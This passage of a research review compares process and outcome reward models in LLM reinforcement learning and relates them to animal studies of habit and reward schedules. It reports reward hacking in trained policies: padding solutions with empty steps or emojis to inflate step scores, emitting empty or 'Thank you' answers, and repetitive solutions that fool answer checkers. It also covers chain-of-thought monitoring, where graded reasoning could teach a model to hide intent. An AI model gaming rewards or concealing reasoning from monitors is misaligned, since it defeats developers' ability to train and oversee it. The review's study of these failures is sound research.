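Suppose the estimates for the milk solution with a slip at the end are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Their ordinary average is 0.3. The weighted average is 0.44 if α is 1 and 0.86 if α is 0.2. A small α gives most of the weight to the step judged most likely to be wrong, since one wrong step can make a whole solution wrong. Taking only the highest estimate did not work, because the model then learned to give meaningful estimates only at the last step, as an ORM does.

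On ProcessBench, which tests how well a model finds the first error in a solution, the method scored 40.2 on average with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 38.1 for the best other method that learned without human step labels. The principle fails when a model reaches a right answer through an error. The milk solution with two cancelling errors would train the scorer to accept four wrong steps. Jia, Fang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say their method still performs worse than PRMs trained on human labels. They have not yet used it to train a policy.

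The table shows the average scores these methods give in the four-step example, assuming that the scorers are perfect and that the completer and the prover are as able as the policy.

| Source of the score | Correct first step | Wrong first step | True but useless line after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human correctness label | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Success of any of eight continuations | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
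| Share of continuations that succeed | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Change in the chance of success | 0.09 | −0.37 | 0 |
| Weakest-link score (1 = no error so far) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Of these scores, only the change in the chance of success is zero for a useless line. With the others, the incentive to pad a solution depends on how the developer combines the step scores.

### Turning scores into a reward for the solution

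Suppose each valid step scores 1. If the reward is the sum of the scores, a four-step solution gets 4, and the same solution padded to ten valid steps gets 10. If the reward is the mean or the minimum, both get 1.

The mean still rewards padding when some steps score low. A four-step solution with one wrong step has a mean of 0.75, and adding six useless lines that each score 1 raises it to 0.9. Padding can also raise the mean of a correct solution if its step scores vary. With scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, the mean is 0.85, and repeating the last line six more times raises it to 0.94. Gao and colleagues found this weakness when they repeated the last sentence of correct solutions. With enough copies, the repetitive version received a higher length-normalised reward than the original.

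The same team also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the sum of the PRM's step scores and a reward for right answers. A right answer earned five points, and each step earned at most one. The model solved 24.9% of MATH problems before training and 30.6% after training that rewarded only right answers. With the step scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training questions.

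The cause was visible in the solutions, where the number of steps rose sharply and many steps only named a task without doing it. One solution had a line that read only "Establish formula", which the PRM scored 0.96. Later lines were single words or an emoji, but each still scored between 0.12 and 0.20 and added to the sum, and the solution's total reward reached 146. Six lines that score 0.9 are worth more than a right answer. Designers call this reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways they did not intend.

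Gao and colleagues propose a remedy called Clip, which subtracts a threshold from every score and turns any positive result into zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a line that scores 0.98 earns 0 and a line that scores 0.2 earns −0.7, so padding can at best earn nothing. With Clip, accuracy recovered to 30.3%, slightly below the result of rewarding only right answers. Adding a second remedy, Delta, raised it to 31.4%. For this model, preventing the exploit improved accuracy far more than the step scores did.

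A PRM may also give high scores to fluent solutions that end in a wrong answer. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) addresses this with a method called PROGRS. The method averages each solution's step scores, with a deduction if they are erratic, and adds the result to the usual credit for the answer. Correct solutions keep their full scores, but wrong ones first have the average score of all the wrong solutions to the same problem subtracted. One wrong solution scored 0.736 where that average was 0.643, so only 0.093 was added to its credit for the answer.

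With this centring, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 74.9% of a standard set of 500 MATH problems. Without it, the model solved 67.8%, less than the 69.7% it achieved with outcome reward alone and twice as many samples per problem.

The subtraction applies only to wrong solutions, so it widens the gap between right and wrong ones, which has the same effect as a larger reward for right answers. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue instead that it leaves the average update unchanged and only makes it less noisy, which would be true if they subtracted the same number from every solution. Their results fit the larger-reward explanation. With four samples per problem, subtracting one average from all solutions gave an accuracy of 63.8%, while PROGRS reached 74.1%. Some of the apparent gain from better use of step scores may therefore come from a stronger outcome reward.

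When every sampled solution to a hard problem is wrong, the credit for answers cancels out and only the step scores remain. The policy then learns to write the kind of wrong solution that the PRM rates highest.

### How far credit reaches back

Once the steps have scores, the algorithm has to assign credit for those scores to particular steps. The first row of the table shows hypothetical PRM scores for a failed solution. The other rows show the credit each step receives before the algorithm subtracts any baseline.

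| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score, which is also the credit if each step counts only for itself | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Sum of the step's own score and all later scores | 0.9 | 0.0 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Minimum-form credit (Cheng and colleagues) | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

In minimum-form credit, every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst score, and the steps after it receive nothing. The same PRM scored the same text in all three cases, and all three systems could be called process-supervised. But the first encourages step 2, the second has no effect on it, and the third discourages it.

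The credit horizon also determines whether training can reinforce a step for what it leads to. If steps get credit for later scores, training can reinforce a dull step that makes good steps possible, but also a step that manipulates later scores. If each step is credited only with its own score, neither gets this extra credit. Uesato and colleagues removed it by treating each step as a separate episode, and a training method called MONA removes it deliberately as a safety measure. Even then, a step's own score can still reflect what is likely to follow. A progress reward, for example, credits a step for raising the chance of a right answer.

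A short horizon does not prevent padding either. In the four-step example, an attempt at the next real step is right 80% of the time, so it earns an average step-correctness reward of 0.8. A trivially true line always earns 1. A policy that learns from each step's own score would therefore learn to write the trivial line instead, even though the total number of lines does not affect that score.

Many systems use different horizons for different rewards. Delta, the second remedy from Gao and colleagues, subtracts the next step's score from each step's score and gives the last step no score. In a five-step solution with scores r₁ to r₅, the rewards from step 2 onwards are r₂ − r₃, r₃ − r₄, r₄ and 0, which add up to r₂. So step 2 gets credit for its own score and for the final answer, but for no other step's score. Wang and colleagues similarly compare rewards within each stretch that ends at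 a milestone, then add credit for the whole task to every action.

Cheng and colleagues compared the sum of step scores with the minimum, using a PRM trained on human labels collected by Lightman and colleagues. The PRM tended to give high scores to opening lines that planned a solution and low scores to wrong calculations. The sum therefore encouraged the plans and discouraged the calculations, and the policy learned to plan without solving anything. Training with the sum collapsed after 25 model updates. By update 80, a 7-billion-parameter math model's average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training.

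Minimum-form training stayed stable for over 200 training steps. It reached an average of 49.3%, against 48.3% for a policy trained only on answer checking, and needed about 30% as many training steps to match that policy's accuracy on MATH problems. But using the minimum encourages the policy to write less, since every extra line is another chance of a low score. At training step 270, the policy began to produce empty answers or irrelevant answers such as "Thank you." The PRM scores each line using only the text up to that point, so a harmless opening gets the same score whether or not a solution follows.

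Cheng and colleagues could see the exploit because they also recorded whether the answers were right, without using this in training. The process reward rose while the number of right answers fell sharply, and this happened in all their runs that relied on the PRM alone. The 49.3% comes from the best version of the model saved during training, so it does not measure how badly the policy performed by the end.

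Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. For this model, nearly all of the improvement came from one benchmark, AMC23. On the other four, it averaged 46.0%, compared with 45.3% with answer checking alone. The other two base models improved more evenly. Answer checking can also be exploited. In another run, which combined it with doubled process rewards, the policy began writing long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker still accepted, and training collapsed within five updates.

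These failures show that a policy adapts to what its reward depends on, including features nobody meant to reward, but not that it pursues a high score. It may write another easy line to get the reward such lines bring, or because one easy line has come to trigger the next. The step count rises in both cases, and neither research team ran a test that could distinguish these explanations.

### DeepSeek-R1 and what has changed since

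*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a prominent reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose developers tried PRMs early on and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, lists their reasons. They had trouble dividing general reasoning into small steps and telling whether each step was right. They also wrote that a PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and that using one requires extra machinery to retrain it.

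DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first version of the model, earned reward from rules that checked its answers and format. Its developers were concerned about reward hacking, so they avoided all learned reward models, not only those that score steps. The final model, which the literature treats as the standard example of outcome reward, was also rewarded for how it wrote. The developers added a reward for language consistency to stop it from mixing languages. This slightly reduced performance but made the output easier to read.

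Researchers have since made progress on each objection but resolved none. Milestones give agents steps that a program can verify, but reasoning in prose still doesn't divide naturally into steps. Automatic labels are cheaper than human ones but less accurate. Minimum-form credit delayed hacking from training step 25 to step 270, but Cheng and colleagues still call hacking inevitable when a PRM is the only source of reward. They recommend retraining the PRM as the policy changes. Jia, Fang and colleagues suggest that their labels would suit this retraining because the labels require no extra sampling, but they have not tried it.

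*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* concluded in 2025 that PRMs do not outperform ORMs in reinforcement learning, probably because PRMs have had too little training data. The more successful recent methods combine step scores with an outcome reward. These include Clip and Delta, PROGRS, the milestone method and the best runs in *Stop Summation*, all tested on models of at most about 7 billion parameters. Because the policies in these experiments learned from both kinds of reward, their behaviour could not show what step rewards do on their own.

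### Keeping graders away from the chain of thought

OpenAI has a different reason to avoid step rewards on a model's reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes that automated monitors read the chain of thought and flag signs of harmful behaviour. This depends on the reasoning including things that training discourages in the output, such as an intent to misbehave. If developers rewarded the reasoning for looking acceptable, a model could learn to leave them out.

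In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI states that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. These graders are language models that score a record of what the model did, and the score helps determine the reward. Reasoning can therefore affect the reward only through the answers and actions that follow it. Developers could still reward individual steps outside the chain of thought, such as tool calls.

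OpenAI has not always kept to the practice. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses a report in which OpenAI disclosed that graders had scored chains of thought during some training of recent models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, including its analysis of evidence that the accidental grading had not made the models' reasoning harder to monitor.

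## Reading the experiments that compare process and outcome supervision

Experiments disagree about whether process or outcome supervision works better, partly because they differ so much in design. Four questions make them easier to compare:

1. Did the researchers train a policy, or only a verifier, which is a reward model that picks the best of several finished solutions?
2. Did both arms of the experiment (the groups under comparison) get the same information?
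3. What did the researchers measure?
4. Did they test anything after changing the reward or the task?

A policy can acquire a habit from rewards only if it was trained on them. If one method uses worked solutions and the other uses only final answers, any difference in results may arise because worked solutions teach more, regardless of whether steps or whole answers are rewarded. Habits and goal-directed actions look alike while the rewards stay the same, so only a test after the rewards change could distinguish them.

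### Wrong answers and wrong steps on GSM8K

Uesato and colleagues trained policies based on a language model with 70 billion parameters. Some started from the original model with five worked examples in its prompt, and others from a version that had learned to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K. Uesato and colleagues count this imitation as process supervision because the model learns from every line of a solution.

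They then improved the policies by expert iteration, in which a policy makes many attempts at a problem and is trained to imitate the best ones. Depending on the arm of the experiment, the best attempts were those with right answers, those with the highest ORM scores, or those built by choosing the candidate with the highest PRM score at each step. In the tests below, each policy wrote 96 solutions to a problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model's scores decided the final answer.

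The table gives error rates in percent. For each model, two raters judged solutions that had reached the right answer. The range after each trace error runs from the share of these solutions that both raters faulted to the share that at least one faulted.

| Starting policy | Further training on | Selection by | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Right answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) |
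| Imitation | Nothing | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) |
| Imitation | Right answers | Majority vote | 20.2 | 12.1 (4.6–19.6) |
| Prompted | Right answers | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) |
| Prompted | ORM scores | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) |
| Imitation | Nothing | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitation | Right answers | ORM | 14.2 | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) |
| Imitation | ORM scores | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) |
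| Imitation | PRM scores | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) |

Uesato and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of supervision lead to similar final-answer error rates, citing the 23.5% and 22.3% in the first two rows. Neither of those policies received a step reward; one learned from its own right answers and the other from human solutions. Their similar error rates show that, when only the final answer matters, a policy can learn about as much from a final answer of one to four tokens per question as from a worked solution of several hundred.

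They also conclude that a low trace error requires process-based feedback or a reward model that imitates it. They compare a trace error of 12.4%, which they call the best result for training directly on right answers, with 3.8% for training on scores from a process reward model (PRM). But the policy with 12.4% started from a prompt, while the one with 3.8% started from imitation. Another of their policies started from imitation, trained on right answers and reached 3.7%. The three policies that started from imitation, had further training and used a reward model for selection have trace errors between 3.4% and 3.8%, a difference of less than one solution in the 200 that raters judged per model.

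So most of the gap between 12.4% and 3.8% apparently comes from imitating human solutions before any training with rewards. The ORM in the imitation arm had this advantage too, because its training began from the imitation model. Selection also had a large effect, since using the ORM to choose among the imitation model's solutions cut trace error from 11.4% to 4.4% without further training the policy.

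Uesato and colleagues don't report trace error for the PRM-trained policy without a PRM to select among its solutions. They do report its final-answer error when it writes one solution, always taking the most likely next token, which comes closest to measuring the policy's own behaviour. The imitation model gets 41.1% of answers wrong this way. Training on right answers lowers that to 35.0%, training on PRM scores to 34.4%, and training on ORM scores to 31.2%. By this measure, step scores improved the policy about as much as answer checking did, and less than whole-solution scores did.

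The trace errors are also noisy. For the policy with 12.4%, both raters found a fault in only 2.1% of solutions, and at least one did in 22.8%. If a wrong step counts only when both raters see it, the contrast with the PRM-trained policy shrinks to 2.1% against 0.5%, or about four solutions in 200 against one. Across all models, the raters agreed on 87% of solutions, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when raters always agree, was only 0.34. Faults are harder to agree on when the answer is right, because the mistake is often subtle. One rater also faulted a solution whose only flaw was a blank line.

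### An outcome model that learned to check steps

The PRM-trained policy learned from individually selected steps, while the ORM-trained policy learned from whole solutions, each selected by a single score. PRM training treated each step as a separate episode, so it selected steps by the PRM's score for the solution so far, regardless of what came later.

The two reward models were less different than you might expect from their names. The PRM began as a copy of the ORM and was then trained on only 1,560 labelled solutions. The ORM was trained only on final answers, yet it agreed with human step labels on 85% of steps and with labels based on the final answer on only 77%.

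Part of this difference is unavoidable. In the milk solution with a slip at the end, outcome labels mark all four lines as wrong, although nobody could have known from the first line that the solution would fail. An ORM that rates the first line highly therefore contradicts the outcome label and matches the step label. But Uesato and colleagues found that the ORM's predictions were also closer to the step labels at the last step, where the two labels differ only if faulty reasoning has led to a right answer. They suggest that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer.

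This makes ORM training a poor example of pure outcome reward, because the policy earned more for sound steps even though the reward model was trained only on final-answer labels. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. In fields where bad steps can produce good outcomes, the two kinds of reward would favour different behaviour, so comparing them would be more informative.

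Uesato and colleagues also tested six systems on 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH, a dataset the systems had not trained on. The six did not include the PRM-trained policy. Final-answer errors ranged from 63.2% to 67.7%, with no noticeable pattern by type of supervision. The problems were new, but the test changed neither the value of a right answer nor its dependence on the steps, so it measured transfer of skill.

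### Trace error as evidence

Trace error seems the most relevant measure for the question about habits and goals, because it concerns how a policy reaches its answer. But a difference in trace error can have several explanations besides a change in goals. One is that a policy that calculates better makes fewer errors of every kind. If the model in the earlier four-step example got each step right with probability 0.9 instead of 0.8, its trace error would fall from 12.6% to 5.0% even if its goals stayed the same.

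Trace error also leaves out every solution with a wrong answer, so it may compare two policies on different problems. Suppose one policy solves 100 problems and makes a wrong step in five of them. Another solves the same 100 equally well, plus 20 harder ones, and makes a wrong step in seven of the harder ones. Its trace error is 12 in 120, or 10%, twice that of the first policy, even though it is better at math.

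A correct step doesn't show why the policy wrote it. The raters would accept the line "68 − 18 = 50" whether the policy was calculating this morning's milk in order to find the revenue or had learned to subtract whenever a problem contains "fewer than". A false step is equally ambiguous. A policy whose only goal was a correct final answer would have no reason to fix a badly worded line that didn't affect that answer, like the one about Tyrion going out "6 face masks every day".

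The written steps also may not be how the model reaches its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) separates two properties of a chain of thought. A chain is causally important if the answer depends on it, and verifiable if a reader could follow it to the same answer. After reinforcement learning on final answers alone, causal importance fell on 19 of 40 reasoning tasks and verifiability fell on 17. The result is mixed, since neither property fell on most of the tasks, but it means researchers cannot assume that a policy's steps produce its answers. If the answer would be the same without a step, devaluing the answer does not test anything about that step.

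### Experiments that trained only a verifier

The best-known evidence for process supervision comes from Lightman and colleagues, who had a version of GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. When their PRM chose one solution per problem, 78.2% of the answers were right, compared with 72.4% when the ORM chose from the same solutions. They did not use either model's scores to train a policy with reinforcement learning, so the result shows only how well each model picked correct solutions.

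The two reward models also had different training sets. The ORM was trained on 100 ordinary solutions to each problem, about ten times as many in total as the PRM. The PRM was trained mostly on wrong solutions that an earlier PRM had rated highly, because these best expose that model's mistakes. Only about 14% of the PRM's training solutions ended in a right answer. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that these training sets do not allow a direct comparison.

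The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM replaced the human annotators. They trained three series of smaller reward models on the same solutions with different labels. Answer checking, used for the first series, would label the milk solution correct because its two errors cancel. If the large PRM judged well, it would reject the whole solution in the second series, and in the third it would also identify the first line as the location of the first error.

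The third series chose right answers most often at every size of training set, and the second did noticeably better than the first. So a verifier benefits from a stricter definition of a correct solution, and benefits further from learning where the first error is. Most comparisons change both at once, but here the second and third series share a judge and a set of solutions, and the third adds only the location of the first error. This experiment isolates the value of finer labels better than any other in this literature, but only for a verifier.

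Lightman and colleagues also tested their large reward models on recent exams that the underlying model could not have seen. With 100 solutions to choose from, the PRM got 72.9% of 234 questions right and the ORM 63.8%. The PRM's lead ranged from 17.8 percentage points in calculus (eight of 45 questions) to 4.1 points in the AMC mathematics competitions (about three of 84). On all three Advanced Placement exams (calculus, chemistry and physics), the ORM did worse than a simple majority vote, so the PRM's lead on those exams partly reflects the ORM's poor performance.

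"Let's Verify Step by Step" argues from its results that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better. It considers process supervision safer because it rewards a chain of thought that people endorse. That argument is about a policy that learns from step rewards, and the paper's experiment does not include one.

PRMs do not always beat ORMs. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four types of verifier in 14 domains. Among verifiers that output a score directly, ORMs and PRMs performed equally well. Among verifiers that write out a judgement, PRMs were not competitive, and ORMs gave the most consistent gains of all four types.

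By contrast, a comparison on tool use favored process supervision, but the result depends heavily on one choice. In *ToolComp*, Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) collected 485 tasks that require a chain of tool calls, such as a web search followed by a calculation. They trained an ORM and several PRMs on synthetic attempts that GPT-4o had judged and corrected, then had each verifier pick one of 30 attempts at each task. When an 8-billion-parameter model made the attempts, the PRM picked a correct one 42.65% of the time and the ORM 23.89%. When a fine-tuned version of that model made them, the PRM reached 60.25%, about 11 points more than the ORM.

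For this figure, each attempt received the score of its best step. The alternatives did far worse with the same PRM:

| Score for the whole attempt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest step score | 60.25% |
| Average step score | 25.74% |
| Lowest step score | 23.68% |
| Product of the step scores | 23.06% |

With the product, the rule that Lightman and colleagues used, the PRM would have lost to the ORM by a wide margin. Nath and colleagues explain that the average and the minimum penalise an agent for an early mistake even if it recovers. The highest score usually comes from a late step, which is a better sign that the attempt succeeded. The successful PRM therefore worked rather like an outcome model. Finer labels did not help. PRMs that learned to judge the thought, the choice of tool and the tool's input separately reached at most 49.48%. Nath and colleagues compared all these versions on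 the benchmark itself and reported the best, which favours the PRM somewhat. They too left training a policy for later work.

### More recent experiments that trained a policy

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or rewards that a program can check), Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) studied how the size of the rewarded unit affects a policy. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, using the same GRPO settings throughout, and varied how much of the reward depended on the steps versus the final answer. They measured accuracy on the full test set and reasoning quality on 45 questions.

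| Reward | Right answers | Valid reasoning | Deviation from reference length | Share of steps that match the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 33.13% | 0.56 | 3.00 | 0.79 |
| Steps only | 63.73% | 0.22 | 6.49 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 steps, 0.1 answer | 61.10% | 0.60 | 3.49 | 0.84 |
| Answer only | 53.75% | 0.40 | 3.64 | 0.77 |

Rewarding only steps gave 10 percentage points more right answers than rewarding only the answer. The abstract says it also made the steps more valid and brought the length of solutions closer to the reference, but the measurements contradict both claims. The steps-only policy reasoned validly on about 10 of the 45 questions, compared with 18 for the answer-only policy, and its solutions were much further from the reference in length. The difference in valid reasoning could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the abstract. The abstract's description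 fits the policy with 0.9 of its reward on steps.

The step reward also used more information than the answer reward. A step earned reward if its result matched a calculation in GSM8K's reference solution, while the answer reward used only the solution's last number. Matching can also miss correct steps. In the milk problem, a model that first adds 68 and 82 correctly gets 150, but that step earns no reward if the reference adds all three amounts at once.

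The step reward also gives each solution a single score, which is the share of steps that match, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. A wrong line in a mostly correct solution is therefore still rewarded. The step reward adds partial credit to answer checking, so GRPO can learn from a problem even when all five sampled solutions fail. That partial credit could explain the gain in accuracy without finer credit for individual steps.

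Palandye and colleagues trained each policy only once, so they caution that the 10-point gap is indicative, not statistically confirmed. A policy with 0.5 of its reward on steps got 57.40% right, but one with 0.1 on steps got 49.30%, less than the policy with no step reward. They suspect a conflict between the two rewards, but chance variation between training runs could produce the same drop.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, trained agents that answer questions by searching for documents. Their method, ReasonRAG, rates an action, such as a search query, by continuing from it several times. The rating is the average of

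(correctness of the final answer) × α^(number of steps)

where α is at most 1 and makes long routes less valuable. With an α of 0.9, a right answer after three steps counts for 0.73, and one after five steps for 0.59. The agent then learns from pairs of alternative actions in the same situation. Training makes the higher-rated action more likely relative to the lower-rated one. Apart from the preference for short routes, the ratings depend only on final answers, so this resembles a progress reward more than a correctness label.

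The percentages in the next table are averages over five sets of questions. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. All the agents used the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 22.0% |
| Imitation of the preferred actions | 23.9% |
| Outcome reward, 5,000 questions | 21.3% |
| Outcome reward, 10,000 questions | 32.0% |
| Step-level preferences, about 5,000 questions | 34.5% |

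With the same number of questions, the step-trained agent scored 13 points higher than the outcome-trained agent. But the agents also differed in their data and algorithms. The step-trained agent learned from fixed pairs of better and worse actions, which GPT-4o, a much stronger model, had written after an extensive search through alternatives. The outcome-trained agent learned by reinforcement learning on its own new attempts. Imitating GPT-4o's preferred actions raised accuracy by only two points, so access to better text can't be the whole explanation. Comparing better and worse actions clearly helped, but whether it would have helped as much with the agent's own actions is untested. Doubling the outcome-trained agent's questions removed most of its disadvantage, which suggests that the step ratings mainly made learning faster.

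*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a larger and better-matched comparison than the one on GSM8K. Models with 7 billion parameters were trained by reinforcement learning with rewards from checked answers, from a PRM, or from a PRM plus checked answers on a tenth of the data. The researchers kept all other training settings the same and used the minimum-form credit that Cheng and colleagues had introduced to delay reward hacking.

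Reward hacking undermined the comparison. Some policies trained with a PRM alone began to exploit it before training ended, so the researchers evaluated the last version saved before this happened. Others hacked their reward so quickly that they could not be evaluated. The reported accuracy of a PRM-trained policy may therefore reflect its best period, while that of an answer-trained policy reflects its final state. The same model also learned different exploits from a PRM trained without labels than from one trained on step labels, so process rewards can affect behaviour differently even when everything else is equal.

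*ScalePRM* (2025) supports the same point with accuracy results. Policies trained on scores from a PRM that reasons in writing before judging each step averaged 41.13% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.0% for a PRM that judges steps directly. An ORM gave 33.53%, and rewards based on known right answers gave 38%. The two PRMs differed by about seven points, while the weaker one beat the ORM by about half a point, so in this experiment the quality of the judge mattered far more than whether it scored steps or solutions.

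A policy can also learn from step information without separate step rewards. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues use step scores to choose which solutions the policy learns from, keeping right answers with high step scores and wrong answers with low ones. They report over 4% better accuracy than from blending step and final-answer rewards. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) includes a method that rewards a right answer only if every step is also right. Both methods use step information but still reward whole solutions. An improvement from either would be evidence that step information is useful, but would not show the effect of rewarding individual steps.

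### What the studies tested after a change

The table applies the four questions to the main comparisons.

| Study | Policy or verifier trained | Equal information in both arms | What the researchers measured | Test after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Both | No. Some policies also imitated human solutions | Final-answer error, trace error | New problems |
| Lightman and colleagues, large models | Verifier | No. Different solutions and labels | Right answers after selection | New exams |
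| Lightman and colleagues, small models | Verifier | Same solutions. One arm also learned where errors were | Right answers after selection | None |
| Nath and colleagues | Verifier | No. Only the PRM learned from step labels | Right answers after selection | None |
| Palandye and colleagues | Policy | No. Step reward used reference solutions | Right answers, validity and length of reasoning | None |
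| Zhang and colleagues | Policy | No. Step ratings used GPT-4o's attempts | Right answers | New question sets |
| *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* | Both | Same settings, different sources of reward | Right answers | None |

None of these studies included a devaluation or contingency degradation test. The tests on new problems changed only the situation. A goal-directed policy might fail them because it lacks the skill, and a habitual one might pass because the new problems trigger the same steps as the old ones.

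Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, show how much such results depend on the task. They trained a model with 107 million parameters on artificial puzzles about people and objects. The reward was 0.2 for a right answer, 1 if the written reasoning was also right, and 0 for a wrong answer. They then measured how often at least one of 128 attempts got both the reasoning and the answer right. On puzzles of a length or complexity outside the training range, the model kept about 50% to 70% of its gains for three kinds of reasoning. For the fourth kind, working backwards to a missing event, it did worse than before the training. Because the same reward scheme produced both good and bad transfer, a model's failure on unfamiliar problems is not evidence that its rewards made it act from habit.

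Two other papers from 2026 come closer to the psychological tests. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes how researchers could devalue an outcome for a language-model agent. However, it is about competing explanations of behaviour in psychiatric patients and does not compare process with outcome rewards.

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) reports an experiment on reward contingency, in which researchers trained pairs of copies of a model. One copy's rewards depended on its actions, while its "yoked" partner received rewards that carried no information about what it had done. On later test targets, the copies with control gained an average of 3.24 points more in expected net reward than their partners, and they gained more in all eight pairs of the main comparison. Compared with copies that had learned from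 no rewards, the copies with control gained 3.81 points more and the yoked copies 0.56 points more, though the 0.56-point difference could be due to chance.

Contingency during training can therefore change how a language model learns afterwards. A degradation test would have to start with a behaviour the model had already learned.

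## Applying what animal and human experiments show about reward schedules

None of the comparisons of process and outcome supervision tested for habits, so the nearest evidence comes from experiments in which psychologists controlled the rewards given to animals and people. These experiments varied the schedule and delay of reward, the signals that preceded it, and the number of actions needed to earn it. A result can be used to predict something about language models only if the variable has a counterpart in training, and several of these variables have only a poor one.

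### Ratio and interval schedules

The earliest attempts to show that rats press a lever for the sake of its outcome all failed. *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) points out that they all used interval schedules, in which a press is rewarded only after some time has passed. Adams and Dickinson succeeded in 1981 with a ratio schedule, in which every press has the same chance of being rewarded.

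Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams compared ratio and interval schedules directly in 1983. Rats press at different speeds on the two schedules, which changes how often a press produces food, so the experimenters matched the groups on the chance of food per press in one comparison and on the rate of food earned in another. In both comparisons, devaluing the food reduced pressing in the ratio-trained rats but not in the interval-trained ones. When the groups earned food at the same rate, the ratio-trained rats had a lower chance of food per press because they pressed faster, so a high chance of reward can't be what kept them goal-directed.

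In *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding*, Barker, Glen and colleagues (2018) found the same difference within individual mice. Each mouse had a ratio lever and an interval lever and pressed them about equally fast. Pressing fell more on the ratio lever than on the interval lever after the mice had drunk their fill of the sucrose they worked for, and also when sucrose arrived regardless of pressing. Barker and colleagues caution that fullness itself, or a difference in how quickly mice stop pressing each lever when it goes unrewarded, may have contributed to the first result.

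An interval schedule rewards waiting, because food is more likely to be available after a long pause. It also weakens the link between working harder and earning more. If a rat presses B times a minute, it earns Y rewards a minute, where

ratio schedule: Y = nB

interval schedule: Y = B / (tB + a)

Here n is the chance of reward per press, t is the average interval in minutes, and a depends on the conditions of the experiment. Suppose n is 1/20 and both t and a are 1. If a rat speeds up from 20 to 60 presses a minute, its rewards rise from 1 pellet a minute to 3 on the ratio schedule, but only from 0.95 to 0.98 on the interval schedule.

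Perez and Dickinson doubt that the reward for waiting matters, because of an experiment by Kosaki and Dickinson. All the rats worked on interval schedules, but some could choose between two levers that produced different foods. Those rats stayed goal-directed, even when tested with only one lever. Rats trained with a single lever did not, though their schedule rewarded waiting just as much.

Perez and Dickinson instead turn Dickinson's 1985 proposal about correlation into a formal theory. The animal remembers a series of recent time samples, each with a number of responses b and a number of outcomes r, and computes

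rate correlation = cov(b, r) / (s_b × s_r)

where cov is the covariance and s_b and s_r are the standard deviations. In this invented example, half of the presses pay on either schedule, but the correlations are very different.

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Pellets per press | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | | |
| Pellets, ratio schedule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
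| Pellets, interval schedule | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

Rats keep pressing the lever on interval schedules even though the correlation between pressing and reward is low, so the theory also needs a habit system, which strengthens a response when reward closely follows it. The theory adds the two systems' outputs together.

Experiments with people give the theory some support. Perez and Dickinson cite one in which people judged a key press to be a more effective cause of its outcome after ratio training than after interval training. In *Instrumental behavior in humans is sensitive to the correlation between response rate* (2020), people also responded at a higher rate on ratio schedules than on interval schedules. They responded at the same rate on two kinds of interval schedule that had the same correlation but different chances of reward. Neither result shows whether people would have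 kept responding after the outcome was devalued.

*Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* lists several results that contradict the theory, including an experiment with mice on fixed-interval and variable-interval schedules. Rewards depend on the overall rate of pressing in the same way on both schedules, so the theory gives no reason to expect a difference between them.

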